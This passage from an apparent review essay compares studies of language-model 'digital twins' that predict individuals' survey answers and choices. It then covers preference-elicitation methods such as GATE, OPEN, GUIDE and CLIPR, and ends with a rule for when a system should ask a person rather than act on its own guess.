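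A baseline that always predicts the most common answer has an advantage over the twins because it uses the answers of everyone else in the sample. It would have scored 56.3% on the 132 questions that both surveys included if it had used Americans' answers to the 2022 GSS instead. The twin with demographic facts scored about as well as the baseline that used the sample's answers, without using anyone's answers to the target questions. This could be useful for a question that nobody has answered yet, although the twin would need more than demographic facts to tell people apart.

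Training on other participants' answers improves predictions. With the interview and survey, the open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0% before this fine-tuning and 75.2% afterwards. When fine-tuned with demographic facts alone, it scored only 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on having detailed material about each person. A conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers scored 72.6% using each person's demographic facts and other survey answers. Opus 5.5 matched that score without such training.

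Most of an interview's value seems to come from a fairly small part of it. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bulleted list of facts, it fell to 68.7%, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. Interviews were better for questions about background, work and religion, while survey answers were better for questions about attitudes.

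These percentages can't be compared with the 68% accuracy of relatives predicting treatment choices, because a random guess is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no treatment decision but only 35% of the time on these GSS questions.

Park and colleagues preregistered their main measures, but not the twins with survey answers, the fine-tuned models or the tests for distortion. Several of the researchers have since founded or taken stakes in companies that simulate human behaviour. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before those companies existed, and made the revisions afterwards.

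### Choices that involve money

The games are the closest the study comes to testing what people do. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone who has no say. The other games test trust and cooperation. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the twins' choices were from the participants'.

Twins given demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and twins given the two-hour interview and the survey were off by 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. When people chose a second time, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. A predictor that used the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the twins given the interview and survey did no better.

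The average isn't the best single guess. Suppose that 70 of 100 people give away half their money and 30 give nothing. The average gift is 0.35 of a person's money, and predicting that for everybody misses by 0.21 on average. Predicting half for everybody misses by only 0.15. The fine-tuned models in the study benefited similarly from giving nearly everyone the same answer, and their average errors of 0.24 or 0.25 were the smallest of any model.

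The lack of progress on the games is less damning because there was little room for improvement: people's own choices varied between sessions almost as much as they differed from the average. But the interview and survey answers may also have made the predictions worse. The twins' choices correlated with participants' choices at 0.56 to 0.57 when the twins had only demographic facts or a short self-description, and at 0.45 to 0.50 when they had richer material.

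Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how those values affect what they do when money or their reputation is at stake. One remedy they propose is adding records of past behaviour. They cite earlier work in which a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted that person's later behaviour.

### The Columbia mega-study

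Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions and got far weaker results. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographic facts, mental abilities, attitudes to money, pricing, and classic experiments on biased thinking.

The researchers who built the dataset had already made twins from it and reported that they were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. They did not compare the twins with a model that had only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues made that comparison by inviting the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The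 main twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| What the model had about each person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. With the extra answers, accuracy was 0.002 higher than with the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.014 higher than with no information about the person.

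They improved the correlation more, but only to about 0.20. If answers follow a normal distribution, twins with a correlation of 0.20 would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Twins with only demographic facts would be right about 55% of the time, and a coin toss 50%.

The twins did better than average on some questions. On one about how far people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with all the answers. The twins did worse than usual on political questions and on questions where one answer makes a person look good. They tended to give the respectable answer to questions of the second kind, so a family relying on a twin might never learn about a wish that the patient was embarrassed to admit.

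### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Detailed information about each person improved accuracy over demographic facts by 12 percentage points in the study by Park and colleagues, and by 0.2 points in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Park and colleagues gave credit on the GSS only for exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, which raises the scores of predictions based on little information.

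Suppose that half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 5. A model that knows nothing about anyone predicts 4 every time. A twin correctly identifies which half a person belongs to three times out of four:

| | Exact matches | Accuracy with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 4 for everyone | 0% | 83% |
| The twin | 75% | 92% |

The twin's knowledge is worth 75 points on one measure and about eight on the other.

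The studies also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. They point out that the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study compared each person's answers to different questions, which produces higher figures because most people's profiles are alike. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, which tested several models on Twin-2K-500, reports both kinds of correlation for the same twins. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Correlations within each person were medium to large.

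Different measures can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, however. For GSS questions with ordered answers, the revised study by Park and colleagues also reports a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.76 when people retook the questions themselves. This statistic estimates the correlation between the leanings behind people's answers, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. But if Park and colleagues calculated it one question at a time, as is usual, it is still far above the 0.20 in the mega-study.

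The biggest difference is probably how closely the test questions resembled the material in the prompt. A twin that predicts one GSS answer from a person's other GSS answers can draw on answers about related topics. For example, someone who attends church every week and opposes divorce is more likely than others to oppose abortion. But 279 answers to personality questions are little help in predicting whether someone would let an algorithm screen job applicants.

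Park and colleagues' results support this explanation. The richer material improved neither accuracy nor correlation in the games for money, which were unlike anything in the interview or the surveys. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests the explanation more directly by predicting answers to a personality test. A selection of relevant answers worked almost as well as all the answers, and demographic facts worked much less well. Adding hundreds of irrelevant answers therefore seems to improve predictions only slightly.

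Some of the difference may also come from the newer model, since Opus 5.5 came out well over a year after GPT-4.1. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1. The ordinary GPT-4.1, with the randomness in its answers turned down, gave the best overall results, with a correlation of only 0.232. The models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, some of them more recent, scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, no better than the 72% that the dataset's creators had reported. The mega-study's data are public, so anyone could test whether Opus 5.5 does better.

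### Stereotypes

Digital twins make some systematic errors, which matter more than random ones because averaging over many predictions doesn't remove them. One is to treat a person as a typical member of their group. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, but 0.57 among twins given only demographic facts. Real conservatives therefore disagree with each other, and agree with liberals, much more often than their twins do. Giving the twins interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.38, which removed more than half of the excess.

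Peng and colleagues looked for stereotyping by measuring how far apart sets of answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers from twins given over 500 answers were 0.132 away from those of twins given demographic facts, 0.175 from those of a model given no personal information, and 0.252 from those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

This comparison slightly understates how well the twins match real people. All three sets of predictions came from the same model, so they share its tendencies, while people's answers also contain random variation that no twin could predict. Park and colleagues found that people agreed with themselves 80% of the time. Twins with demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey were closer to the person, agreeing with the generic simulation 64% of the time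 and with the person 73% of the time.

### Too little variety

Twins also differ from each other less than people do. In the mega-study, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers was 70% of people's for twins given demographic facts and 87% for twins given the interview and survey.

Researchers generally treat this as a defect, and it is one if the aim is to simulate a population. It is not necessarily a defect in predictions about individuals. If a predictor keeps its average squared error as low as possible, the spread of its predictions is

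$$\text{SD}(\text{predictions}) = r \times \text{SD}(\text{answers})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and answers. Suppose that people's answers average 4 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that a twin's correlation with them is 0.2. The twin knows very little about anyone, so its best guesses all lie close to 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. If it made bolder guesses to look more like a real crowd, it would be further from the truth about most individuals.

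The same set of single answers therefore can't serve both purposes. To estimate how many customers would hate a product, a company needs twins that sometimes give extreme answers, while a daughter who wants to know what her mother would choose needs her mother's most likely answer, and ideally an estimate of how likely it is.

Park and colleagues found a related problem when they ran the five experiments on their twins. Twins with demographic facts exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those with the interview and survey by 4.9. In one experiment where the participants showed no significant effect, the twins with demographic facts and the twins with survey answers showed significant effects in opposite directions.

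### Too much knowledge and reason

Language models are trained on far more text than the people they imitate have read, and it is hard to keep that extra knowledge out of their answers. In a classic experiment on anchoring, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa. Their estimates tend to shift towards the number. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, the number hardly affected the estimates of the twins, which are language models set up to imitate particular people. On three of the models, the twins gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time.

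The same twins were also too willing to accept a vaccine. About 45% of people typically refuse vaccination in the scenario used, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% on five of the six models. A twin with this fault would be a poor guide to the wishes of a patient who distrusts a treatment for reasons her doctors think are mistaken.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a study of retirement, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*. They made twins of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using the same European survey that asked Swiss respondents whether they wanted resuscitation. Twins given seven demographic facts about a person answered too many finance and arithmetic questions correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. Their opinions also drifted towards the average. Twins given about 175 of the person's answers had these faults to a lesser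 degree. Two of the researchers also worked on the study by Park and colleagues, so the two studies' findings are not fully independent.

When a model reproduces a human bias, it may be repeating descriptions of the bias in its training data. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a default option, as people often do. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment but none in a new version that Peng and colleagues designed. A twin that passes well-known tests may therefore still fail to predict how someone would react to an unfamiliar choice.

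In the economic games, the models made the corresponding error of favouring whichever choice earned the most money. Neither the interviews nor the survey answers reduced this error. Fine-tuning reversed it, making the models more generous than the participants. For the other seven distortions that Park and colleagues measured, the interview and survey closed 46% to 64% of the gap between demographic twins and people.

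### People who differ from the majority

Predicting an individual's choices is most valuable when that person disagrees with most people, but the evidence that language models can do this is discouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, including 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a donated kidney in the prompt hardly improved language models' predictions, while a small neural network fitted to the same decisions was right about 82% of the time.

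Another experiment in the same study suggests how much of the 82% comes from knowing the individual. In it, 132 people each made 40 choices between pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers trained models on 30 decisions from every person and tested them on the other ten, without identifying who had made each decision, so the models could learn only what people in general tend to choose. A simple decision tree was right 77.6% of the time, and the best fine-tuned language model 76.7%. If the two tests were about equally difficult, knowing the individual's own decisions added only four or five percentage points.

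Before this training, four open language models were right only 54% to 58% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Their predictions were wrong mostly because they misjudged what people in general choose. For example, many models gave more weight to drinking habits than to age, whereas most people did the reverse. A person's 20 decisions contain the information needed to correct this, but a language model has to work out the weights from a list of cases, whereas the small network is fitted by directly adjusting its weights until it reproduces the decisions.

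The models also rarely recognised when someone was undecided. In a version of the task that let people flip a coin instead of choosing, the untrained models never predicted that anyone would. The fine-tuned models sometimes did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had preferred the coin.

Di Cursi and colleagues gave four models the posts of 125 Facebook users with unusual personalities and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each user would. They then compared the results with the users' real scores. GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Scores drawn at random from the general population would be off by an average of 0.68.

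This comparison makes GPT-4's predictions look better than they are. For normally distributed scores, a random draw misses by about 1.4 times as much as always predicting the average. Always predicting the average would therefore have missed by roughly 0.5, about the same as GPT-4. Two of the smaller models missed by only 0.47 without seeing any of the user's posts.

GPT-4's errors also differed widely between users. It missed by about 0.2 points for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but by about 1.1 points for the quarter with the lowest, which was worse than random draws from the population. Most users of the app were fairly open to experience, so a model that describes everyone as open will look accurate on average but be badly wrong about those who aren't.

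Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving the models more of a user's posts sometimes reduced the errors, sometimes made no difference and sometimes increased them. In another experiment, they gave the models the user's true personality scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 then filled in the personality test convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Most of the models could not consistently use the right information even when they had it, so a lack of information was not their only difficulty.

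These were old models, three of them small, and a few hundred words of Facebook posts contain much less information than a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues' results with Opus 5.5 are more encouraging, at least for groups. When the twins had only demographic facts, their accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups they predicted best and worst. With the interview and survey, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gaps by education and income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. A twin can still be wrong about an unusual member of any of these groups, such as a devout woman who wants none of the treatments most devout people accept.

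## Which questions would an AI system need to ask?

A language model predicts a person's answers best when it has already seen that person's answers to closely related questions. A system that can choose its questions therefore has an advantage over one that has to rely on existing emails or survey answers. Suppose the mother had spent 20 minutes with such a system a year before her stroke. It couldn't have asked her about every illness and treatment, so it would have needed questions whose answers helped predict what she would say about the others.

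### What each kind of question reveals

The quickest method is to ask people to rate or rank what matters to them. The mother might rate comfort, independence and a longer life five out of five each. These ratings show what she cares about, but not how much of one thing she would give up for another, which is what her doctors need to know. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, found this weakness even with news articles. Participants ranked the importance of ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A program also estimated weights for these features from a few of each participant's choices, and the weights predicted further choices better than the rankings did. A ranking by importance may also hide dislikes, because someone who can't stand politics could reasonably put it near the top.

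Asking a person to choose between two options forces them to make a trade-off that they could avoid when giving a rating. But the choice covers only the features that the options include, and it doesn't reveal the person's reasons.

A dilemma puts the trade-off into a concrete situation, and the details may remind people of things they hadn't considered. For example, the system might ask the mother whether she would want a ventilator if she had a stroke at 80 and a 10% chance of going home. If she says no, the reason could be her age, the odds or the ventilator, and the system has to change one detail at a time to find out which. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a system under development in Singapore, uses a series of scenarios to learn how priorities such as comfort and independence change with the circumstances.

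In an open interview, people can explain themselves and bring up things nobody thought to ask about, such as the year the mother spent nursing her brother. Park and colleagues found interviews and survey answers about equally useful for predicting other survey answers. But someone can talk about her values for two hours without saying which of them she would give up.

A system can also draft a decision for the person to correct, which is easier for them than describing a preference from scratch. CIPHER, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, infers preferences from the edits users make to a language model's output. The reason for a correction is often unclear. A man who replaces hot coffee with iced tea may dislike coffee, hot drinks or caffeine. People may also leave a poor draft uncorrected out of inertia, as employees do with a default pension contribution. Above all, learning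 from corrections requires decisions that recur and mistakes that do little harm, so it suits a kitchen robot better than a decision about resuscitation.

### What a comparison measures

The usual model of comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are how much a person wants two options, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

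This is the noisy-rational model from the dessert example, applied to two options with $\beta$ set to 1. Suppose comfort care at home is worth 1.2 to the mother and further treatment in hospital is worth 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so she would choose home about 69% of the time.

How often she chooses home depends only on the difference in value between the two options. If both were worth ten points less, she would still choose home 69% of the time, so the comparison can't reveal that she finds both unbearable. To find that out, a system has to offer "neither" as an answer.

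To predict choices that a person has never made, researchers usually assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. They can then estimate the weights from comparisons between some treatments and apply them to others. This assumption fails for absolute refusals. If a Jehovah's Witness won't accept blood whatever the odds, no improvement in the other features would change the answer, so a large negative weight on blood doesn't capture the refusal.

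### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

When people compare two courses of action, they might judge how well each turned out or how good the decisions were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that a system can learn the wrong thing if it assumes people are judging one when they are judging the other. Nearly all the work they reviewed, including work on training chatbots, assumed that people judge how well each course of action turned out, measured by the rewards collected along the way.

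They illustrate the difference with a vehicle that loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination. Suppose that two vans start five steps away. One drives two steps towards the destination and the other drives two steps away from it. Both have lost two points, so a model based on rewards so far predicts that people will be indifferent. Knox and colleagues propose a measure of decision quality instead, which they call regret:

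$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big)$$

$R$ is the reward collected so far, and $V$ is the most reward the van could still collect from a given place. The first van has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second is now seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the first van 98% of the time.

The distinction matters even more when luck plays a part. To adapt another of their examples, suppose that an operation has an even chance of a good result and a bad one, and that the bad result is worth −10 to the patient and no operation is worth 0. If she compares outcomes, she will rank the good result first, no operation second and the bad result last, whether the good result is worth 9 or 11. But the operation's average value is −0.5 if the good result is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so she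 should have the operation only in the second case. If she never makes a mistake in comparing outcomes, no number of these comparisons will show which case she is in. Comparing decisions will show it, because if the good result is worth 11 she will endorse the choice to operate even when it went badly.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour if people compare the quality of decisions (the regret model), but not always if they compare the rewards collected (the reward model). To find out which comparison people make, the researchers had 50 people compare short routes in a game about a delivery van, which gave 1,812 answers. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to people's actual answers. The loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for the reward model and 0.57 for the regret model,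 equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model therefore fits better but leaves a lot unexplained.

The regret model produced near-perfect driving more often than the reward model with roughly 20 to 90 answers, and both models always did with 180 or more. Participants had learned the game's payoffs beforehand, and the researchers excluded people who misunderstood them, so the experiment shows how people compare routes when they already know what counts as success.

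Knox and colleagues suspect that people can make either kind of comparison, depending on their training and how researchers ask. A system should therefore specify whether it is asking which result someone would rather have or which choice was more sensible given the odds. Judging decisions also takes expertise, which patients may lack. It may be better to ask a patient to choose between gambles with stated odds, like the choice between fruit and a chance of cake. She then only has to judge how much she wants each result, and her answers still show which risks she would take.

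### Choosing the next question

A system with limited time should ask the question that will teach it most, given what it already knows. The usual method is a loop:

1. List the preferences the person might have and give each a probability.
2. For each candidate question, calculate how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty on average.
3. Ask the best question.
4. Update the probabilities in light of the answer.
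5. Repeat until further answers would not change the choice.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible preference. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. If $\theta$ is the person's preference and $y$ the answer to question $q$, the expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, q)\big]$$

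Suppose the mother is equally likely to put comfort first or a longer life first. She would say yes to a certain question with probability 0.9 if she puts comfort first, and with probability 0.1 if she puts a longer life first. Whatever she answers, the system will then assign a probability of 90% to one of the two priorities. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information. If the probabilities of a yes were 0.6 and 0.4, the system would assign only 60% to the likelier priority, and the question would yield 0.03 bits.

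The difference is larger in practice than it looks. To become 90% sure using only the weaker kind of question, the system would need one answer to come up six more times than the other, which would take about 25 questions on average.

Later questions are usually less useful. After a yes to the first good question, another equally good one would yield only 0.21 bits of information, and its answer might not change the plan. Suppose comfort care is the right plan if there is more than a 40% chance that the mother puts comfort first. After one yes the chance is 90%, and a no to the next question would only lower it to 50%, so the plan would stay the same either way. Two noes in a row could change it, but the chance of getting them is only 9%.

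All these figures depend on knowing how each type of person answers. Suppose the mother says yes to everything out of politeness, as people of either type might. After three yeses, the system would be 99.9% sure that she puts comfort first, although her answers gave no evidence of this. The loop uses its model of the person both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, so an error in the model affects both.

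### Letting a language model ask

Older versions of this loop needed a programmer to list in advance everything that might matter. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model come up with the questions instead, and called this generative active task elicitation (GATE). They simply instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions given the conversation so far. In one version it invented cases for the user to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open-ended ones.

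Li and colleagues tested GATE with 388 people on three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes using either GATE or an alternative method, then judged new examples, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript. One alternative was to write a paragraph describing their own preferences. For articles, another was to label examples from a large collection.

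GATE beat the paragraphs users wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every topic, though the difference on the topic of stealing bread could be due to chance. For articles, GATE also beat labelling examples, and open questions did especially well. Users generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

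On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the users' paragraphs than with no information. The difference may have been noise, but some people also contradicted themselves. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". Asking about concrete cases can reveal where people's judgements differ from the rules they state.

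Questions can also change what people want. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written paragraphs, but with 20 to 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect.

GPT-4 had no explicit record of what it was still unsure about, so Handa and colleagues combined a language model with the loop in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to readers. A separate program keeps many possible sets of weights for these features. From all 990 pairs of options with two features each, it selects the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into words, with invented articles as examples.

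Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition, who chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's comparisons were more informative than those GPT-4 generated unaided. Given the same answers, OPEN's weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. The predictions were much worse when people had to interpret bare lists of features instead of questions in plain language.

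When GPT-4 made the predictions, though, the open-ended questions it wrote worked far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN's overall lead came from the predictions of its statistical model, which couldn't use open-ended answers. The obvious next step was to have a statistical model learn from both open-ended answers and comparisons.

### Finding out what matters first

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, designed for many kinds of decision and tested on choosing investments. Its statistical model can learn from free text, comparisons between options, judgements about which of two concerns matters more, and absolute rules. GUIDE first tries to discover what the person cares about, then asks questions to estimate how much each concern matters to them. For investments, it also uses a survey of American investors to form expectations about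 people like the user.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE only on simulated users. Claude Sonnet 5 played five kinds of investor, each with a hidden scoring rule, and GUIDE recommended one of 75 portfolios after every answer. Regret is how far the recommended portfolio's score falls below the best one's. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, another system that combines a language model with statistical question choice. After five questions, GUIDE's regret was 0.038, more than 90% lower than either other system's.

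The comparison gave GUIDE two advantages. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. The simulated investors also scored portfolios by adding up weighted features, as GUIDE assumes people do. Frontier language models that asked their own questions came much closer to GUIDE than OPEN and PEBOL did. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these models for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

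Comparing GUIDE with reduced versions of itself is more informative. The table shows how much of the initial regret each version removed per question, up to its best recommendation. All three versions used the survey of investors.

| Simulated investor | Comparisons only | Discovery, then comparisons | Discovery, then all kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, aggressive | 20% | 24% | 32% |
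| Mid-career, balanced | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Retired, cautious | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Concerned with sustainability | 1% | 24% | 25% |
| Concerned with global spread | 3% | 28% | 13% |

Discovery made the most difference for the last two investors, whose concerns a standard list is most likely to miss. Without it, the system kept asking them to compare things that mattered less to them. A system that asked the mother only about comfort, independence and survival would have the same problem if she most wanted to die in her own house.

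The extra kinds of question helped early on, but after about five questions the full system's recommendations sometimes got worse. The version with only comparisons kept improving and ended with lower regret for some investors. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that a late question of a different type can disturb estimates that were already good.

It is uncertain how far results from simulated users apply to people. Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, and it imitated people's views well on articles and email addresses but not on stealing bread. Newer models may do better, but a simulated investor still has fixed preference weights, while a real investor may be working theirs out during the conversation.

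### Turning answers into rules

GATE keeps what it has learned as a transcript, which the model has to reinterpret for every decision. CLIPR, a system described in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), turns the answers into a short list of rules in plain English. It first looks through some typical tasks to see which preferences would affect the choice, then asks about those that are still unclear. If its decisions later go unusually badly, it can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions it has already made.

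Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with simulated users, and on kitchen tasks with 30 people aged 18 to 30. In the study with people, CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five open questions at the start. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences. For the simulated users, it shows the better of two versions of CIPHER.

| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | No information about the user |
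|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests, simulated users | 83.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| Tidying objects away, simulated users | 47.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 28.0 |
| Fetching objects, simulated users | 67.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 30.8 |
| Familiar kitchen situations, 30 people | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 | not tested |
| New kitchen situations, 30 people | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 | not tested |

CLIPR's lead in familiar situations is large and statistically significant. But the written rules may not explain all of it, because CLIPR could ask more questions after it made mistakes, while GATE had only the opening conversation. The study with people kept one fixed profile of preferences for all three systems, so it doesn't show how CLIPR performs when someone's preferences change. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that CLIPR assumes stable preferences.

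The advantage of a written rule is that the user can read it and object. In the study, 96.7% of participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. But details can be lost when preferences are written as rules. In one conversation, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR's rule was to avoid it after lunch, so someone who eats at noon would stop drinking coffee an hour or more too early. The participant also said that they liked sweet things and would choose fruit over chips, but the snack rule included only a preference for healthier options. A person who skims the list could easily approve both rules, and a similar loss of detail in an advance directive could be serious.

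### How many questions are enough?

The questions a system needs to ask depend on how many options there are and how much it knows at the start. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. Singling out one of 75 equally likely portfolios takes about 6.2 bits, or at least seven perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers, or about 12 as reliable as the mother's answer to the good question. GUIDE came close to the best portfolio after five answers because it started with population data and an opening message, and its questions allowed fuller answers than yes or no. The second-best portfolio may also be nearly as good as the best, which would make it easier to come close.

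If the choice is only between accepting and refusing one treatment, a few questions may be enough, provided they cover what the choice depends on. More general systems need more questions. In the tests with simulated users, GATE did better with 15 questions than with five. But when GPT-4 predicted cancer patients' choices, giving it more than ten earlier choices improved its predictions only a little.

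The choice of questions matters as well as their number. In the experiment described in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, randomising the questions hardly changed GPT-4's average accuracy but increased the standard deviation between patients from 7.8 percentage points to 10.9. This is probably because some patients' sets contained more informative questions than others. Selecting the questions carefully would avoid leaving this to chance.

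A system also needs a reliable way to tell when it has asked enough, and people's feeling that it understands them is a poor guide. Participants who answered comparison questions written by GPT-4 thought at first that the questions covered their preferences well. They were much less sure after seeing the test articles, and predictions from their answers were no more accurate than those from other methods. Discussing an advance directive had a similar effect on families.

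The model's own confidence may be no better a guide to when to stop asking. CLIPR ends its opening questions when the language model judges that it has enough information. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on another set of patients' choices. GPT-4's stated confidence was already 75.6 after one example choice, and about 79 after both three and five. In the cancer experiment, GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time after five examples. The two experiments used different data, so they don't prove that GPT-4 was overconfident, but a confidence score that starts high and barely changes can't be used to decide when to stop.

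GUIDE has a more principled rule. It stops asking questions when the remaining plausible preferences rank the portfolios in nearly the same order, and that order has been stable for several questions. This is close to stopping when another answer wouldn't change the choice, but it is stricter than necessary, because the recommendation doesn't depend on which portfolio comes 40th.

### Which answers apply to new situations?

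CLIPR's results suggest that answers to general questions are useful beyond the situations people had in mind when answering. In new situations, GATE did almost as well with the raw conversation as CLIPR did with its rules, and the difference could be due to chance. CIPHER, which learned from corrections, did significantly worse than CLIPR. This makes sense because someone who says they prefer cold drinks has given a rule that covers every drink, while a correction from coffee to iced tea could fit several rules.

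However, all three systems scored higher in the new situations than in the familiar ones, so the new ones were probably easier. The objects, company or time of day changed, and some of the tasks had nothing to do with kitchens, but the situations involved the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food. The test therefore doesn't show that answers about one preference help to predict another, and the weak results of digital twins on unfamiliar questions suggest that such answers often don't.

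Examples of past choices are less dependable than questions. With simulated users, a model that saw about ten examples with the right answers scored 82.8% on kitchen requests, matching CLIPR. When it had to fetch objects for a user with a strict order of preference in each of ten categories, it scored 27.4%, no better than with no information. A handful of examples can't cover ten rankings, but a system can ask for a whole ranking in one question.

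For the mother, the most promising sequence would start with open questions about what she hopes for and fears, so that the system doesn't depend on a standard list. It could then use comparisons and gambles with stated odds to measure how she trades those things against each other. Next, it could write down what it had learned as rules and test each one on a case designed to break it. For example, if she said she never wanted a ventilator, it could ask whether she would accept two days on one after an operation that would probably succeed. If she said yes, the rule would need an exception, which her daughter could not have known about from the rule alone.

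## When should an AI system act on an inference, and when should it ask?

A system should ask a person what they want if the expected loss from acting on its best guess is larger than the cost of asking plus the loss that remains after the answer. Write $p$ for the probability that the guess is right, $L$ for the loss if it is wrong, $c$ for the cost of asking and $a$ for the probability that the person's answer is right. Asking is better when

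$$(1-p)L > c + (1-a)L$$

The last term accounts for people misreading questions, answering in a hurry and changing their minds. Suppose a mistake is a loss of 10, an interruption is a loss of 1 and answers are right 95% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, however good the guess is. Acting has an expected loss of 2 at 80% confidence, so the system should ask, but 0.5 at 95% confidence, so it should act. The two losses are equal at 85% confidence, which is $a - c/L$. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes in a user's preferences from false entries in an assistant's memory, derives a similar rule.

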